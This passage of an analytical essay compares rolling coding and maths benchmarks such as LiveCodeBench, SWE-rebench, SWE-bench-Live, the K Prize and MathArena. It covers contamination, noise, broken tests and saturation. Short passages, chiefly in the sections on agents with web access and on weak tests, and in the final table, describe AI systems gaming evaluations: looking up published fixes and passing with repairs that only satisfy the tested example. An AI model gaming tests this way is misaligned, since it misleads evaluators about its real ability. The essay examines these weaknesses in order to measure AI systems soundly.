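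LiveCodeBench has since become too easy to separate the top models clearly, as often happens to benchmarks. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on 1 September 2026 with 90.52%, and the top seven models were within 2.3 points of each other. Vals AI, a company that tests models, now lists the benchmark as archived. New problems alone would not have prevented this. In 2024 the best models failed most contest problems, so Jain and colleagues left out those they thought too hard to be informative and took AtCoder problems only from its beginners' contests, which stay about equally easy from month to month.

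Evaluators have also stopped moving the window. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on LiveCodeBench 2408* (2026), a page that tracks published scores, lists results from March 2026 on a window labelled 2408 to 2505, apparently August 2024 to May 2025. The problems were by then ten to 19 months old, while several of the models had been out for only weeks or months. A fixed window helps developers compare new models with older ones in launch announcements. But for a model trained in late 2025, those problems are a fixed benchmark with published answers.

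LiveBench, which Colin White and colleagues released in 2024, applies the same idea to coding and other subjects, including mathematics, reasoning, language and data analysis. Its questions draw on recent contests, papers, news articles and datasets. A program grades responses against known answers, so no model has to judge them. The organisers replace questions from time to time and delay publishing the newest ones. The delay gives some protection against training on those questions, but a model may still have read the news article on which a question is based.

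### LiveCodeBench Pro and ratings without a maximum

One response to saturation is to use harder problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* takes its problems from Codeforces, the ICPC (a university contest) and the International Olympiad in Informatics (for school students), and continually adds new ones. Medallists from such contests classify each problem and review failed programs line by line. In the original 2025 results, the best model without outside tools solved 53% of the medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones.

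The benchmark also replaces the percentage with a rating. According to Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2026), the organisers treat each model as a contestant on Codeforces, where ratings run from about 800 for a novice to about 3,800 for the best people. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a contestant rated *r* solves a problem rated *d* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *r*)/400))

In May 2026 Codesota listed Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rating of 2,887 and GPT-5 with 2,176. By the Elo formula, Gemini should solve 94% of problems rated 2,400 and 14% of those rated 3,200, while GPT-5 should solve about 22% and 0.3%.

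A rating has no fixed maximum, and it adjusts for changes in difficulty. A model that solves half of a hard month's problems gets a higher rating than one that solves half of an easy month's, because each problem's difficulty is measured from human contestants' results. ForecastBench has to estimate such differences statistically. The rating method assumes that problems have the same relative difficulty for models as for people, but *LiveCodeBench Pro* itself found that they don't. Models did relatively well on problems whose difficulty lies in writing a lot of careful code. A month with many of those problems would raise the models' ratings even if the models had not changed.

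### SWE-rebench and the changing month

Contest problems are short and self-contained, unlike most paid programming. SWE-rebench instead tests models on repairs to real software. An automated system collects recent bug reports and fixes from GitHub, and the organisers run every model themselves with the same prompts and simple agent program (*SWE-rebench*, 2025). This prevents developers from gaining an advantage with a more elaborate set-up.

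The benchmark tests models on problems only a few weeks old. The January 2026 round had 48 tasks, and SWE-rebench (2026) lists 57 tasks from 46 projects for February. Here are scores for several systems in both rounds, with the January figures from AI-Radar and Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026):

| System | January | February | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
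| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 58.4% | +5.5 |

The models in the table scored higher after a month because the tasks and the rules had changed, not because the models had become better at programming. The organisers removed a limit of 80 steps per task, dropped the worked examples from the prompt, and began to supply the names of functions that the hidden tests call. Claude Code's result suggests that the rules mattered a good deal, though it is only one system on about 50 tasks. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent and uses its own set-up, so it had less to gain from the first two changes, and its score rose much less than the others.

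Subtracting an average monthly change would not make the two rounds comparable. Nine models ran in the standard set-up both times, and their scores rose by 13 to 21 points, averaging about 16. After subtracting that average, GLM-5 would still look five points better than in January, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about three points worse.

The published margins of error can also mislead. SWE-rebench gives Claude Opus 4.6 a standard error of 0.66 points, but that figure evidently covers only the variation between five runs on the same tasks. Opus solved 34 of the 57 tasks every time, solved six in some runs and never solved the other 17. Treating the tasks as a sample of all the bugs that could have come up gives a standard error of about six points and a 95% interval of roughly 12 points each way. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are more precise, but the top 20 entries in February were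 separated by only 7.3 points, or about four tasks.

A model's score is clean only if the model is older than the tasks, so SWE-rebench marks a result as possibly contaminated if any task predates the model's release. The version of GPT-5.4 in the February ranking is dated 5 March, after the task window closed, so its fifth place falls under that warning. Waiting for a newer batch of tasks would remove the doubt but bring back part of the delay that rolling benchmarks are supposed to avoid.

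An agent with web access could find the published fix, whatever its age. The organisers turn off web search for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They couldn't do this for another agent, Junie, so they checked by hand that its runs had not relied on anything online beyond the project's repository.

SWE-rebench was still running in mid-2026. WinCentral reported a later round in which GPT-5.5 scored 58.9% at medium effort and 62.7% at its highest setting, at a cost of about $0.98 and $2.25 per task. These scores are lower than GPT-5.2's in February, but the two rounds used different tasks, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 is worse. A monthly benchmark can rank models within a round, but it can measure progress between rounds only if some models or tasks stay the same.

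### SWE-bench-Live and the frozen leaderboard

Microsoft researchers tried to keep some tasks the same between updates. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, built the first version of their benchmark from 1,319 bug reports filed between January 2024 and April 2025 in 93 Python projects. Installing such projects by hand so that their tests would run had taken more than 200 hours for the earlier SWE-Gym dataset. Zhang and colleagues gave this job to an AI agent called RepoLaunch, which made monthly updates look feasible.

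Their best combination, the agent program OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fixed 19.25% of the bugs, compared with 43.20% on SWE-bench Verified with the same settings. Zhang and colleagues see this gap as a sign of overfitting to the older benchmark, and they point out that the system did somewhat better on new bugs from projects in SWE-bench (22.96%) than on bugs from other projects (18.89%).

Neither comparison is conclusive. The four-point difference is little more than one standard error, because only 216 bugs came from the old projects. If the system scored just 23% on new bugs from familiar projects, familiarity with the projects can't explain most of the gap. Some of the remaining 20 points may well come from memorised answers, since OpenAI later found that leading models could recite some of the fixes. But OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified to remove flawed tasks, while an automated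 process chose the new ones. A cleaner set of tasks would produce higher scores even if no model had seen the answers.

The system's success rate changed little from one quarter's bugs to the next, although many of the 2024 fixes could have been in the training data of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. A fix that appears once on GitHub may be much harder to memorise than one from a famous benchmark that people have copied many times.

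Difficulty varied far more with the size of the repair. The system fixed 48% of bugs when the human solution changed fewer than five lines in one file, under 10% when it touched three or more files, and none when it touched seven or more. If 10% of the tasks shifted from the smallest repairs to those touching three or more files, the overall score would fall by about four points.

In September 2025, Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live* team announced that it would add 50 checked bugs a month to the main test set but freeze two smaller sets used for leaderboards, to keep rankings comparable. When the team added results for Claude 4.5 in December 2025, it noted that the model might have seen the answers to the frozen sets, because its knowledge extended to July 2025. Although the benchmark kept collecting new bugs, the frozen leaderboards still tested new models on old ones.

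Software tasks can also stop working as the packages they rely on change. RepoLaunch reduces this problem by installing only package versions that existed on the date of the bug. Even so, Microsoft advises users to run the known correct fix three times before testing a model and to discard any task where the fix fails. Users may then calculate their score from the tasks that still work on their own machines, so two teams can report results from somewhat different sets of tasks.

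The project is still growing, though not monthly. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,077 tasks from 431 projects in languages such as C++, Java and Rust. The tasks come from six selected months, the latest being July and August 2026, because the team lacked the time and computing power to cover every month. The team started with 2,200 candidates in C and C++ and ended with 253. The others had unreliable descriptions, would not install or had no test that failed before the fix and passed after it. The tasks therefore under-represent the bugs that programmers have to fix in software that is hard to install.

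### The K Prize and sealed entries

The K Prize avoids the problem of training cutoffs by collecting its test problems after entries close. Konwinski (2024), a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, promised $1 million to the first open-source system to score over 90% on a version of SWE-bench that nobody could have seen. Entrants had to submit a complete working system. After the first deadline passed, Konwinski (2025) reported in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that 616 teams had entered and that collection of the test problems would now begin.

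A fix exists by the time the organisers run the entries, but nobody could have built it into a system submitted weeks earlier. The entries run without an internet connection, so they can't look it up. This protects against contamination nearly as well as a stored forecast does, and it doesn't rely on a developer's account of its training data. However, the results take longer to arrive. Entries closed by 12 March 2025, and Konwinski planned to announce winners on 11 June.

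The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, which ruled out the largest commercial models, so Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* was wrong to describe this as the score of "top AI models". *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* quotes Konwinski as saying the scores would have been different if the big laboratories had entered their biggest models.

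The same restriction makes the design hard to extend to those models, because a company would have to hand over its most valuable software or let an outsider seal it on the company's own machines. Konwinski promised further rounds, but no later result seems to have appeared, and the published score is now too old to be strong evidence about current systems.

### Tests that pass wrong programs and fail right ones

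Automatic grading depends on the quality of the tests, even if it looks more objective than a ruling on whether a politician has "announced plans to retire". LiveCodeBench has an average of 17 tests per problem. If a wrong program had an independent 10% chance of failing each test, it would have about a one-in-six chance of passing all 17. LeetCode keeps its full tests secret, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that generate test inputs. These inputs may miss unusual cases that a contest's own judges would include.

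In SWE-bench-Live, half of the tasks have just one test that fails before the repair and passes after it. The typical task also has nearly 1,900 tests that check whether the rest of the software still works, but a model can pass those by changing very little. A repair that handles only the tested example would count as a success.

Tests can also be too strict. A hidden test may call a function by a name that the human developer chose but that isn't in the bug report. Before SWE-rebench began to supply such names, a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail the test. In SWE-rebench's October 2025 round, all the models together, with five attempts each, solved 72.5% of the tasks. The score alone doesn't show whether the remaining tasks were too difficult or had tests that no correct solution could pass.

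This makes the real maximum uncertain. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks as broken. If all of them reject correct code, a perfect programmer would score about 70%. A score above the honest maximum is a warning sign. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% in September, or 15 failures on a set of 500. The set includes the 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved, so if Vals AI ran all 500, Opus 5 must have passed at least 16 of them. Exposure to the answers is a simpler explanation than good guessing.

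Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every coding leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, leak checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. This is harder for a rolling benchmark, because auditors have only weeks to examine a monthly batch of problems before the next one replaces it.

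A slower alternative is to write the problems by hand and keep them secret. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had working engineers write 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects and published only 24 of them. Nearly half of the tasks come with trial solutions, some correct but unusual and others lazy or deliberately deceptive, and the grader must classify them all correctly before the task is used. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

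Secrecy does not fully protect the hidden tasks, because evaluators who test a commercial model send them to its developer's servers. The tasks will also stay the same as models improve, and Pigott chose the final 100 because they were difficult for current models. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how much ordinary engineering work a model can do.

### Mathematics and programming contests

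Established contests give AI researchers new problems, written and checked by experts, at no cost. Testing models on past contests instead is like backtesting a forecasting model on events that have already happened. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compared models with the medal thresholds of past contests and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have reached silver at the IOI and o4-mini gold at the ICPC World Finals. But the problems and solutions had been public, in some cases for years, so these results could partly reflect memorization.

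*MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. Its software extracts each problem and final answer, then collects and checks the models' solutions. The team tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven 2025 competitions. They found real progress and confirmed that contamination had affected older mathematics benchmarks.

A model whose weights were fixed before a contest can't have trained on its solutions. But contestants and enthusiasts often post solutions within hours, so a model with web access has to take the test almost immediately.

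Even a model with no web access may have been trained on a close match to a "new" problem. In February 2025, a surprisingly small model solved about half of the problems in that year's first AIME, an American contest for school students. The machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos searched the web and found near-copies of several of them on sites such as Quora and Mathematics Stack Exchange, posted long before the contest. Nobody had leaked the paper, but there are only so many suitable ideas for a short problem with a whole-number answer, and contest setters sometimes reinvent old ones.

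These near-copies show that a contest date is weaker protection than it appears, but they may not have caused the high scores. The model might never have seen those pages, or might have solved the problems without them. A better test would be to search for near-copies of every problem and compare each model's success on problems that have them with its success on problems that don't. Forecasting questions also recycle ideas. A template for counting protests is the same every month, but an old count doesn't reveal the new one.

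The best systems have scored at or near the maximum in some contests, which leaves little or no room to measure further improvement. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, for a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42. At the ICPC World Finals that September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems under contest conditions, one more than the best human team, and Google DeepMind's solved ten.

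The International Mathematical Olympiad has only six problems, and in 2025 a contestant needed 35 points for gold, equivalent to five complete solutions. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently, and gets no partial credit. It would win gold about 66% of the time. A weaker system with a 60% chance per problem would still win gold 23% of the time, so one medal does little to distinguish them. MathArena's seven contests had an average of 23 problems each. For a model that solves 80% of such problems, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 16 percentage points after one contest of average length, and 6 after all 162 problems.

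Pooling contests helps, but their difficulty varies from year to year and from one contest to another. Human results can correct for this, as they do for LiveCodeBench Pro, because a model's rank among that year's contestants takes into account how hard the problems were. Grading can also be an obstacle, because a computer can check a whole-number answer instantly but experts have to read and mark an Olympiad proof.

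### Problems nobody has solved

Unsolved research problems, like forecasting questions, have no existing answer that could leak. But organisers don't have to wait for an event to settle them, because they can check a proof as soon as someone produces it, just as they can check a solution to a coding task. If the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can verify every step, and people need only confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

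A problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution that the list's keeper hasn't seen. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, explained that the model had found the solutions in existing papers he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful research.

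A list of open problems also works poorly for routine comparisons. Most systems will score zero on the hardest problems, and we learn little from a failure because the statement may be false or may need ideas that are decades away. But a success is unusually strong evidence, because a flaw in a question set or leaderboard could not explain a computer-checked proof.

### The three designs side by side

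| | Forecasting tournaments | Rolling coding tests | Live contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer leakage | Impossible before the event, if organisers lock forecasts in time | Fixes are often public already, so protection depends on model dates and blocked web access | Answers are secret until the contest and often online within hours |
| Question novelty | New events, often in familiar templates | New bugs and problems, often of familiar kinds | New wording, sometimes with near-copies online |
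| Feedback time | Days to years | Minutes to grade, but weeks to gather tasks | Instant for numerical answers, longer for proofs |
| Noise | High, because outcomes are partly chance and many share a cause | About 12 points each way with 57 tasks | Very high for one contest of 6 to 30 problems |
| Ease of verification | Needs a reliable source and sometimes a disputed ruling | Automatic, but tests can pass wrong code or reject right code | Easy for numerical answers; written proofs need experts |
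| Ceiling | Unknown, because some uncertainty always remains | 100% on paper, less if tasks are broken | Full marks, which AI has already reached in one major contest |
| Openness to gaming | Copying market prices, bold bets and multiple entries | Looking up fixes, choosing a favourable window and exploiting weak tests | Looking up solutions and publicising only the best contest results |
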